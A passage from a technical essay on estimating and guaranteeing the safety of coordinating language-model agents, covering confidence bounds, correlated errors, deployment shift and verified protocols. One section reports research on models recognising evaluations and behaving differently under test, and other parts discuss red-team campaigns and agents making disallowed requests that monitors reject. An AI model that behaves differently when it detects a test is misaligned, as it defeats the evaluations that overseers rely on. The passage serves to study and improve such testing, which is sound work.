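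That example also shows why η is hard to measure. The definition compares the model with the agent after the same complete history, but counting transitions gives only the agent's average behaviour in each state. η was still 0.5 even though the engineer had estimated that average almost perfectly.

Sometimes an engineer knows only how often each step goes wrong overall, and the errors may be correlated. Multiplying the probabilities of success could then underestimate the chance that at least one step goes wrong. Adding the error probabilities always gives an upper bound on that chance. For 61 steps with an error rate of 1% each, the bound is 0.61, while assuming independent errors gives 0.46.

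*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a security rule when the rule depends on unreliable detectors, such as a program that sometimes fails to recognize personal data. The limit holds however the detectors' mistakes are correlated. It still depends on the stated error rates, so it would be wrong if a detector missed more in use than its developers assumed.

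### Can a world model support a safety guarantee?

Researchers disagree about whether such models could ever support strong guarantees about advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

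Checking a fitted model by simulation follows a similar plan, but uses a confidence interval instead of the proof. In the lost-update example, an exact proof about the fitted model would also give 25%, which is wrong for both versions of A.

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a more general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. The most serious threats, such as an engineered virus, involve systems like the human body that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, he says, people couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and would have to keep inspecting physical equipment to check that it still matched the proof.

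Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that guarantees hold only relative to a model, but argues that a useful model doesn't have to describe the whole world. Engineers already use incomplete models to design safety-critical systems.

The two positions are partly compatible, because Dickson's strongest examples come from biology and Ammann's reply is most convincing for engineered systems. Shared files and leases are the easier case, since an engineer can describe a file server accurately. But the system also includes the language model that determines whether an agent rereads a file, and that part is hard to describe.

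Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose allowing for uncertainty about the model by considering many theories instead of fitting one. They weigh the theories by how well they explain the data, and set the limit on the probability of harm using a cautious choice among the plausible ones. For worker A, the theories would include both the careful and the careless version. If the log doesn't record messages or lost updates, it supports both equally, and a cautious limit would be 50%. That limit is correct for either version, though an engineer might find it too high to be useful.

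The method also assumes that the true theory is among those considered. If every theory describes A using states that omit B's message, the theories include neither version of A. All the theories that fit the log then predict that A erases B's work in about 25% of runs, and the cautious limit is also about 25%, even if the real A erases it in half of all runs.

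## Do test runs tell us about deployment?

An engineer can avoid the errors of a fitted model by testing the real agents. For the lease, the engineer gives workers A and B actual files, runs the coordinator as in normal use, and counts the runs with a late write. If 123 of 738 runs contain one, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 14.0% to 19.6%, the same as for that count in simulated runs.

The interval still assumes that the runs are independent of each other and that deployment will produce the same kinds of runs as the tests. In a simulation, the random number generator makes the runs independent, and the second assumption isn't needed because the claim is only about the model. With real agents, the engineer has to check both assumptions.

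### Dependence between steps

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds don't directly apply to language-model agents. Like Okamoto's bound, these bounds limit the probability of an error larger than a chosen margin. The paper's main reason is that the bounds require independent observations, whereas each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it.

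Whether this matters depends on what the engineer counts. Suppose A saves 50 times per run, and it rereads the file before every save in half of all runs and never rereads it in the other half. Twenty runs contain 1,000 saves. If the engineer treats these as independent, Okamoto's formula gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points for the rereading rate. But all the saves within a run are alike, so there are only 20 independent observations, and the margin is 30 points. There is a 13% chance that A rereads in at least 13 of the 20 runs, which would put the estimate at 65% or more. A Markov chain fitted to transition counts can have the same error whenever the agent's next step depends on more than its current state.

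The engineer avoids this difficulty by counting whole runs, because each run is then a single observation, however strongly its steps depend on each other. If every run starts from a fresh state, with a newly drawn task and fresh randomness, the results are independent, and Okamoto's formula and the Clopper-Pearson interval apply unchanged. The same is true of the simulated runs of the lease, where A's save also depends on earlier events.

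Bensalem and colleagues also object that identical instructions may lead to different plans. Sampling is designed to handle this ordinary randomness, so the variation would be a problem only if the probabilities of those plans changed from one run to the next.

Their argument does apply to an agent that never starts afresh, such as one that has worked on the same program for months. The engineer then has only one run. For such cases they suggest martingale bounds, which allow each step to depend on everything before it. Let X<sub>i</sub> be 1 if step i fails and 0 otherwise, and let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability of that failure given the whole history up to then. After k steps,

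P(|(1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> (X<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2kε²</sup>

The right-hand side is the same as in Okamoto's bound, but this result limits only the average risk of the k steps the agent has already taken, not the risk of later steps. In the example, the 1,000 saves show how A behaved in those 20 runs, but it may behave differently in the next 20. Other bounds on the paper's list assume that the influence of old steps fades with time, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps its old messages in its context.

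### Repeating the same prompts

Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. Suppose half of all editing tasks involve short files, on which A never writes late, and half involve long files, on which it writes late with probability 1/3. The overall probability is then 1/6. An engineer picks 100 tasks at random and runs each of them 100 times. If 60 of those tasks involve long files, the estimate will be close to 1/5, and running the same 100 tasks more times won't bring it closer to 1/6.

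Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task, and m the number of runs per task. The variance of the estimate is then the same as for

k<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Statisticians call k<sub>eff</sub> the effective sample size and the denominator the design effect. The correlation equals the variance of the failure probability between tasks, divided by p(1 − p). In this example the variance is 1/36 and p(1 − p) is 5/36, so ρ is 0.2. The 10,000 runs are therefore worth 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 481. An engineer who ignored this would report a margin of about 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, when the correct margin is about 3.3.

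Each task gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent runs, which is five here. The 100 tasks therefore give at most as much information as 500 independent runs, however many times the engineer repeats them.

Measured correlations are often at least this high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, the models ran with random word choice turned off, so repeated answers were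 nearly identical. Using the 6,750 runs as the sample size instead of the 225 test items would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Different prompts don't ensure independent tests if they come from a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, a test set has an effective size of only 29% of its nominal size. Tests run close together in time can also be dependent. If the engineer runs them all on one afternoon when the server is busy, the sample covers only that afternoon's server conditions.

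The simplest remedy is to draw a new task for every run. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correcting for clusters barely changed the standard errors in data from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and prompts rarely repeat.

If only 100 tasks are available, the engineer can treat the share of failures in each task as one observation between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 different tasks. This margin is sound but very cautious. The clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) usually give a narrower interval by estimating from the data how closely results from the same task agree, though it is only approximately correct. Kaur warns against entering the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials,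 and recommends a model that includes the correlation explicitly.

Published test results often lack the details needed for any of these corrections. One of Kaur's examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts, they judged at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive one response at a time, and the card doesn't say how many responses were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful responses, so their share of the sample could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

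### When real work differs from the tests

Even 10,000 independent runs describe only the conditions in which they took place. Suppose 99% of real runs come from situations like those in the tests, and 1% come from situations the tests never included. If f<sub>test</sub> is the probability of failure in the familiar situations and f<sub>new</sub> in the new ones, then

f<sub>real</sub> = 0.99 · f<sub>test</sub> + 0.01 · f<sub>new</sub>

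The tests contain no information about f<sub>new</sub>, which could be as high as 1. The real failure probability can therefore be up to one percentage point higher than the test estimate, however many tests the engineer runs. With 29,956 clean runs, f<sub>test</sub> is at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but f<sub>real</sub> could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

Kaur gives a more extreme case, in which an agent fails only in situations that are almost absent from the tests but make up most of its real work. Such an agent can get a perfect test result and still have a failure rate close to 100% in deployment. So a perfect result puts no limit on failures in deployment unless the engineer assumes some link between the tests and deployment. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity score, prompts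 in the test sets scored about 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so real attacks may resemble the test sets more closely.

Drawing tests from production traffic is the most direct way to make them resemble deployment. The engineer saves a random sample of the tasks users submit and runs the agents on copies of the files. This works only if next month's tasks resemble last month's and the sample doesn't leave out users who refuse to share their data.

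Recorded traffic has a further limit when agents interact. If the recorded A reread the file but the new A saves immediately, B's recorded replies no longer fit. The engineer has to let B and the file server generate new responses from that point, so the test preserves the original task but not the rest of the recorded run.

The engineer can also use production data to check how much is missing from an existing test set. If 299 randomly chosen real tasks include none unlike the tests, the share of new situations is at most 1% at 95% confidence. Recognizing a task unlike the tests is easy when the relevant difference is file length. It is much harder when a failure depends on how A interprets an ambiguous message, because somebody first has to know that the ambiguity matters.

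### Updates, memory and people who choose the inputs

The agents themselves may change after the tests. If a provider updates the model, earlier estimates no longer apply, just as after retraining. Bensalem and colleagues say that the engineer then needs new estimates from fresh runs, although the properties being checked can stay the same.

If the engineer tests twelve monthly versions and wants to be 95% confident in all twelve intervals at once, a margin of 0.05 takes 1,235 runs per version instead of 738.

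Memory kept between runs changes how the agents behave, even without any update. After several successful edits, A might write a note to itself that rereading the file is unnecessary. Its fiftieth lease would then have a different risk from its first, and resetting the memory before every test would hide this difference. The engineer can instead treat a history of 50 leases as one run and start each history with an empty memory. The histories are independent, so the usual formulas apply, but 738 histories require running 36,900 leases.

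The same approach works when B adapts to A, as long as the engineer can run both. If B belongs to another company and can change at any time, the engineer could instead use a range over all schedulers, which assumes nothing about B's choices but may be too wide to be useful.

Users can also choose inputs for the behavior they cause. Suppose one message in 10,000 always makes A ignore its lease and all others are harmless. Random tests will estimate the failure probability at 1 in 10,000, which is correct for users who write messages without regard to the flaw, but an attacker who has found the message can cause a late write every time.

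To test for this, the engineer can hire people to attack the system. Kaur points out that a hundred messages from an expert who adapts each one to the previous replies count as one trial, not a hundred. If five independent campaigns like this all fail, the engineer can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that such a campaign succeeds less than 45% of the time.

A failed campaign can still be good evidence that a system is acceptable if the attackers are known to be skilled. If they succeed 90% of the time against systems that have the flaw and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely when the system is acceptable, so it divides the odds of a flaw by nine. By Kaur's calculation, getting as much evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if a bad system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The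 90% figure has to come from trying the attack on a system known to have the flaw. If the attackers succeed almost as often against acceptable systems, a failed campaign is very weak evidence.

### Bounds that allow for differences

An engineer who expects some difference between tests and deployment can calculate the worst case for a difference of a given size. This is called a distribution-robust bound. If the total variation between the two distributions of situations is at most d, and the agents behave the same way in any given situation, then

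f<sub>real</sub> ≤ f<sub>test</sub> + d

The 1% of new situations is an example with d = 0.01. Alternatively, the engineer can assume that no situation is more than c times as common in deployment as in the tests. Then

f<sub>real</sub> ≤ c · f<sub>test</sub>

Suppose the tests contain equal numbers of short and long files, while 90% of the real files are long. Total variation is 0.4 and c is 1.8. The first bound gives 57%. The second gives 30%, which is the true value, because the long files that make up 90% of real files lead to a late write one time in three. The second bound is especially useful for rare failures. With c = 10, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in the tests means a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in deployment. But the bound doesn't apply if deployment includes situations that never occur in the tests, since c would then be infinite.

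An engineer cannot get d or c from the test results alone, but can estimate them from production data for simple features like file length. Bensalem and colleagues note that no adequate measure of distance exists yet for the meaning of messages and plans.

Conformal prediction sets a limit from logged data without assuming the shape of the distribution. Suppose an engineer has logged 99 editing times and wants to choose a lease length. If the next edit comes from the same source, its time is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the times are ranked. A lease as long as the 95th-shortest logged time therefore limits the probability of a late write on the next edit to 5%, whether editing times are uniform, exponential or lognormal. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs 9,999 logged edits and has to set the lease to the longest time.

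This is an average over all the logs the engineer might have collected. With an unlucky log, the true probability for the chosen lease length could exceed 5%. The method also requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new observations is equally likely. A slower server or a new model would violate this. The new lease could also violate it if the prompt includes the lease length and A spends the extra time reasoning.

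Some versions of conformal prediction allow for gradual change by giving recent observations more weight, and Bensalem and colleagues consider them promising for agents. The guarantee weakens as the difference between the older data and the present grows, and the engineer doesn't know how large that difference is. Bensalem and colleagues also mention anytime-valid methods, which remain correct even if the engineer checks the results after every run. These methods give wider intervals, and an old estimate still doesn't cover an agent that has changed since.

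### Agents that fail together

Engineers often add a second agent to catch the mistakes of the first. Suppose A and a checking agent both read a message about the lease, each misreads it in 5% of runs, and a late write happens only if both do. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, but that is correct only if the errors are independent. In general, if both error rates are p and the errors have correlation ρ,

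P(both fail) = p<sup>2</sup> + ρ · p(1 − p)

The result is 1.2% with ρ = 0.2 and 5% with ρ = 1, where the checker has no effect. Two copies of one language model are likely to misinterpret the same message, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

Bensalem and colleagues say that when several safety layers share a model, assuming independence makes the bounds too pessimistic but still valid. This is true of the probability that at least one layer fails. For two layers with error rates of 5%, that probability is 9.75% if their errors are independent and 5% if they always fail together. But when agents serve as backups, so that damage occurs only if all of them fail, assuming independence makes the system look safer than it is.

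Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the share was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

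These figures describe what happens once both models are wrong, not how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often that happens. It tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors of A and the checker had a correlation of 0.77, the average for the three models, both would fail in 3.9% of runs, nearly 16 times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. This is only an illustration, because errors in numerical forecasts may not be a good guide to errors about leases.

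Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to pick the same wrong option, which could then win the vote.

Kim and colleagues also show that multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can give a badly wrong result. They simulated 20 firms that each rank the same job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview, but in the simulation about 20% received none. Some of this overlap may be justified, because good rankings of the same applicants should agree, but the calculation that assumes independence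 is still wrong.

The engineer can avoid multiplying the agents' separate error rates by testing the whole group and counting the runs in which it fails. The confidence interval then reflects any correlation between the agents' failures. To show at 95% confidence that both agents fail together in at most 0.25% of runs, the engineer needs 1,197 runs without a joint failure. This takes more runs than measuring two error rates of 5% separately, which is probably why engineers are tempted to multiply.

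Shared errors can also affect the test if a language model judges which runs failed. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Detecting late writes doesn't require such a judge, because a file server can compare the time of each save with the time the lease expired.

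Finally, when many customers use the same model, their failures may happen at the same time. With 1,000 leases a day, an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean one late write every ten days, or a hundred on a single day once every 1,000 days. A team that can repair one damaged file a week may not cope with a hundred at once.

### When agents recognise tests

Agents may also behave differently because they are being tested, even if the language model has no hidden aim. If a prompt looks like an exam about leases, A may check its lease more carefully than it would during ordinary work. It could also be less careful if it concludes that the files aren't real and nothing will be damaged.

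Evidence that models can distinguish tests from deployment has grown quickly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identified their purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using internal activations from each of the six models studied.

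*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use in 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

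This measures what models can do when asked directly. It doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, though there is separate evidence that they sometimes do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the activations related to test recognition also changed safety-relevant behaviour, and OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

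The trend continued in late 2026. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects that later versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

Suppose, for example, that A writes late in 1/6 of real runs, recognises 90% of tests, and never writes late in a test it recognises. In the other 10% it behaves as it does in real runs. A will then write late in 1/60 of tests, or 1.7%, and a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of that number. An engineer who knew the 90% figure could divide 1.7% by the remaining 10% to recover the true rate. But a model's statements aren't a reliable measure of how often it recognises tests, since it may notice one without saying so, and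 the correction becomes useless as recognition approaches 100%.

Tests based on production traffic are harder for a model to recognise as tests because most of their content is real. One way to build them is to remove the last response from a real conversation and have the new model write its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

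Li and colleagues found a weakness in this method. How realistic a transcript seemed to the models depended partly on which model had written the original, and conversations from Claude looked the most like real use. The difference remained even after they regenerated up to nine messages at the end. Replacing a few messages therefore doesn't make all transcripts look equally real, although this doesn't prove that models recognise regenerated conversations as tests.

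Only deployed runs certainly show how agents behave in deployment. An engineer can start with a small random share of real leases, back up the files, and have the server record every late write. If the first 299 leases are independent and have no late writes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of a late write is at most 1%, provided later leases are similar. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 leases without a late write, or about a month at 1,000 a day. If the provider updates the model every month, the engineer will have to restart the count about when it finishes.

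## Can the protocol be guaranteed without trusting the agents?

Any estimate of a learned agent's failure rate depends on the agent's behavior, which an update or a new kind of task can change. An engineer can instead try to design the protocol so that it satisfies a given rule whatever the agents decide. The automaton model then treats each decision by a language model as a nondeterministic choice, and an exhaustive search checks whether any sequence of choices violates the rule. If none does, the maximum failure probability over all schedulers (the possible ways of making those choices) is zero, and retraining the agent doesn't change it.

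This result, like any range over schedulers, covers only the moves in the model, and a real agent may try others. An ordinary program therefore has to stand between the agents and whatever they share, and reject every move that is not in the model. The engineer has to trust this program and the proof, but not the agents.

### Repairing a protocol before the agents run

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, built a system that designs, checks and enforces protocols for groups of language-model agents. It works as follows:

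1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task. It lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them, with the messages each channel may carry. This list is the topology.
2. The model writes a short program for each agent, with steps such as sending a message or taking a lock. Where an agent has to decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the program contains an "either/or" that leaves the decision open.
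3. A translator turns the programs into TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. Its model checker, TLC, searches every order of events and every decision.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it prints the run that led there, and the language model uses this run to correct the programs. The search then starts again.
5. Once TLC finds nothing, each agent receives its own program, word for word, in its prompt.
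6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't list.

TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents never reach a state in which none can act, that no agent finishes while still holding a lock, and that no messages remain unread at the end. These properties concern the order of events and include no deadlines, so they could not express the rule that a lease ends after 30 seconds.

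In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into a run. A data analyst prepares figures for four researchers and leaves after serving each of them once. The reviewer then asks one researcher for a revision, and the researcher requests new figures from the analyst, which has already left. The researcher waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. Claude changed the analyst's program so that it tracks which researchers are done instead of counting requests. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

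Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Thirty protocols (62.5%) passed the first search, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed the first search. All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed the first search, including one with seven dining philosophers, because the language model could already supply the standard solution of always taking locks in a fixed order. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs.

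Five other repairs were needed because the search took too long. They made the model smaller, for instance by allowing fewer waiting messages or simplifying what happens when an agent retries a step. The real agents could still retry as before, so the proof does not cover everything they can do. For example, one hard task about a factory counts as verified, but in a later test its search ran out of time with limits of three, five and seven waiting messages per channel. Four other large tasks passed at all three limits.

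The search also can't establish whether Claude understood the task, so a protocol that is free of deadlock may still be for the wrong job. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Four ways to run the same tasks

To find out whether verification helps in practice, Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks in simulated environments with four different kinds of control. They used two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and injected zero, one or two faults. With three repetitions of everything, this came to 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row:

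| Control over the agents | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met | Lock violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verified protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 0 |
| protocol in the prompt, without topology checks | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 8 |
| a mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 0 |
| a shared chat room with no locks or channels | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 879 |

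Comparing the first two rows shows what the monitor adds, since the agents in both had the same tools and similar prompts. The monitor rejected 1,354 requests, about three per run, so the agents often tried actions that their instructions didn't allow. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, it rejected 2,350.

Runs with the mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but the agents met all their objectives in fewer than half of those runs. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when one of the agents' ordinary tools failed. Under the monitor, agents could look for another way to finish as long as they stayed within the topology. Stricter control did help with the weaker model. Switching to GPT-5-nano lowered average completion by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated groups, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

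A second experiment kept the monitor and changed only the protocol. For 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues compared a protocol that had failed the search with one that had passed. With the failed protocols, 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) got stuck, compared with 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. If all these runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 7 to 27 percentage points, but they cover only 15 tasks, so the true uncertainty could easily be larger.

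In one of these tasks, the failed protocol let a developer and a test runner each hold a lock that the other needed. None of its nine runs deadlocked, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a deadlock rate of up to 28%, so testing could easily have missed this flaw, which the search found. But with two injected faults, the agents met 70.8% of their objectives under the failed protocol, compared with 100% under the repaired one.

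### Why verified protocols still got stuck

TLC had found no reachable deadlock in any of the final protocols, yet 38 of the 432 monitored runs ended in deadlock or livelock. The proof assumes that every agent follows its program step by step. The monitor checks only whether a request is on the list, not whether the agent should make it at that point.

In the dining philosophers problem, a single philosopher that disobeys the protocol can cause a deadlock. Suppose the forks are numbered and every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. For all but one of them, that is the left fork. If the remaining philosopher also starts with the left, they can all end up holding one fork and waiting for the other. The monitor would accept every request, because each is for a fork that the philosopher is allowed to take.

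Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to steps taken in the wrong order. In a summary of the work, they say the most immediate next step is to let the monitor record how far each agent has got in its program, so that it could reject a step that comes too early. This may not bring the rate down to zero, because TLC doesn't check for livelock. A reviewer may have good reasons to reject a draft many times, so a rule against endless loops would also forbid correct protocols. Even with the mediator, which makes violations of the coordination rules impossible, 4.5% of runs got stuck. A monitor also can't make an agent act. If an agent takes a lock and then does nothing, it breaks no rule about order, but every agent that needs the lock has to wait.

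With 38 of 432 runs stuck, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 6.3% to 11.9%. This interval applies to how often agents would get stuck on the same 48 tasks under the same conditions. It is too narrow for new tasks, because each task was run nine times and runs of the same task may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.2, as in the earlier example with short and long files, the 432 runs would give only as much information as 432 / (1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 166, independent runs. The interval would then be roughly 4.5% to 13.1%. Tasks from the same scenario may also resemble each other, which would widen it further. Since Xia and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, no interval of this kind estimates how often agents would get stuck in ordinary use.

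### Programs that cannot deadlock

TraceFix writes a protocol and then searches it for deadlocks. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) defines a programming language in which protocols cannot deadlock. A message sequence chart shows each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. In ZipperGen, the software that implements the language, an engineer writes one program for the whole group, with statements such as "the planner sends the plan to the reviewer". Calls to a language model are local actions with unpredictable results. Each condition or loop belongs to one agent, which alone decides how to continue.

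ZipperGen then splits this program into one per agent. Every message becomes a "send" in one program and a matching "receive" in another, so no agent waits for a message that nobody is supposed to send. Agents also need to learn of decisions that other agents make. Suppose A keeps tossing a coin until it lands tails, and B has to perform one step per toss. B can't see the coin, so ZipperGen adds a message from A before each round to tell B whether there will be another. It does the same for every agent that takes part in a condition or loop controlled by another agent.

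Bollig and colleagues prove that any unfinished run of the resulting programs can continue to a proper end, whatever the language models answer. A computer checked every step of the proof, which is written in the proof language Lean. The result holds for every such program, with any number of agents and unlimited queues. TLC, by contrast, has to search each protocol separately, and only up to a limit on the number of waiting messages.

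ZipperGen also avoids the problem with the order of steps. The agent's program calls the language model when it needs an answer and then sends the message itself, so the model cannot send anything out of turn. But the model can influence the coordination only where the engineer has provided a choice, so the engineer has to anticipate each situation in which the group should change course.

The theorem covers only runs in which all loops and calls end. If a language model never returns an answer, the agents that need it wait forever, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The language also has no locks, so two agents working in parallel can use tools to change the same file, and one can erase the other's edit even if no deadlock occurs.

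A program can coordinate its agents correctly and still return the wrong result. In a small experiment, Bollig and colleagues asked six language models to write ZipperGen programs that divide a calculation among three agents. The instructions included a rule that the whole result should be 0 if a division by zero occurred. GPT-4.1 wrote ten programs, all of which passed the checks at the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six returned the right number. The others applied the rule to the division alone, which gave −10. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the checks would still not detect them.

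### Rules about what an agent may do next

Some rules concern the order of a single agent's actions. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as an unpredictable source of choices inside a finite-state machine, whose states record events such as tool calls, memory operations and human approvals. It has 23 templates for rules in temporal logic. One requires an agent to hold an exclusive lock whenever it writes to shared memory, and another forbids it to delete something and later send an email.

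Fang tested several ways of checking such rules on 15 artificial scenarios, each with one violation, using an agent based on GPT-4-turbo. A check of the complete record after the run missed two violations. A check of each action on its own, without temporal logic, missed three. A monitor that applied the rules during the run missed 14, including all those that the annotators had labelled catastrophic. The monitor was built mainly for rules of the form "if this happens, that must follow within a few steps". Fang attributes the misses to violations that stretched over more steps than that, but only seven of the scenarios had violations spread over several steps, so this can't explain all 14.

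The most accurate version thus found violations only after they had happened. Checking a recorded run also gives no information about other runs, unlike searching through all possible choices. Two misses in 15 scenarios are compatible with a detection rate as low as 60%, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

### Combining guarantees from several layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers because different checks need information that becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks its plan against the instructions and the house rules. The operational layer then compares the plan with the actual situation, and might remove a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by stopping it when someone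 steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with a certain probability, and the guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Let p<sub>U</sub>, p<sub>O</sub> and p<sub>F</sub> be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Then

P(all three hold) ≥ p<sub>U</sub> + p<sub>O</sub> + p<sub>F</sub> − 2

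With 0.99 for each layer, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.97. The bound is valid however the failures are related, because it simply adds up the three failure probabilities. An exact value requires conditional probabilities:

P(all three hold) = p<sub>U</sub> · p<sub>O|U</sub> · p<sub>F|OU</sub>

Here p<sub>O|U</sub> is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee holds, and p<sub>F|OU</sub> is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given that the other two hold.

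Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula meant to improve the first bound by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it isn't a lower bound. Suppose the three layers always fail together, in 5% of runs. The first bound is 0.85. Adding 0.05 for each of the three pairs gives 1, which would mean that the system never fails, but the true value is 0.95. Adding only two of the three pairs always gives a valid bound, and here gives exactly 0.95.

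The probabilities have to be estimated from tests, and their uncertainties add up. Suppose an engineer observes 738 runs without a failure in any layer. To be 95% confident about all three layers at once, the engineer can allow each an error probability of 5%/3. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 0.55% per layer and 1.66% in total. Treating the system as a whole, the same 738 runs give an upper bound of 0.41%. Analysing the layers separately is more useful when some of them are ordinary software that an engineer can prove correct, because a proved layer adds nothing to the sum.

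The proposal covers a single agent. In a group, an agent can also mislead another with a false message, even when nobody gave a harmful instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to a person entitled to give it, but they haven't worked it out.

### What enforcement cannot secure

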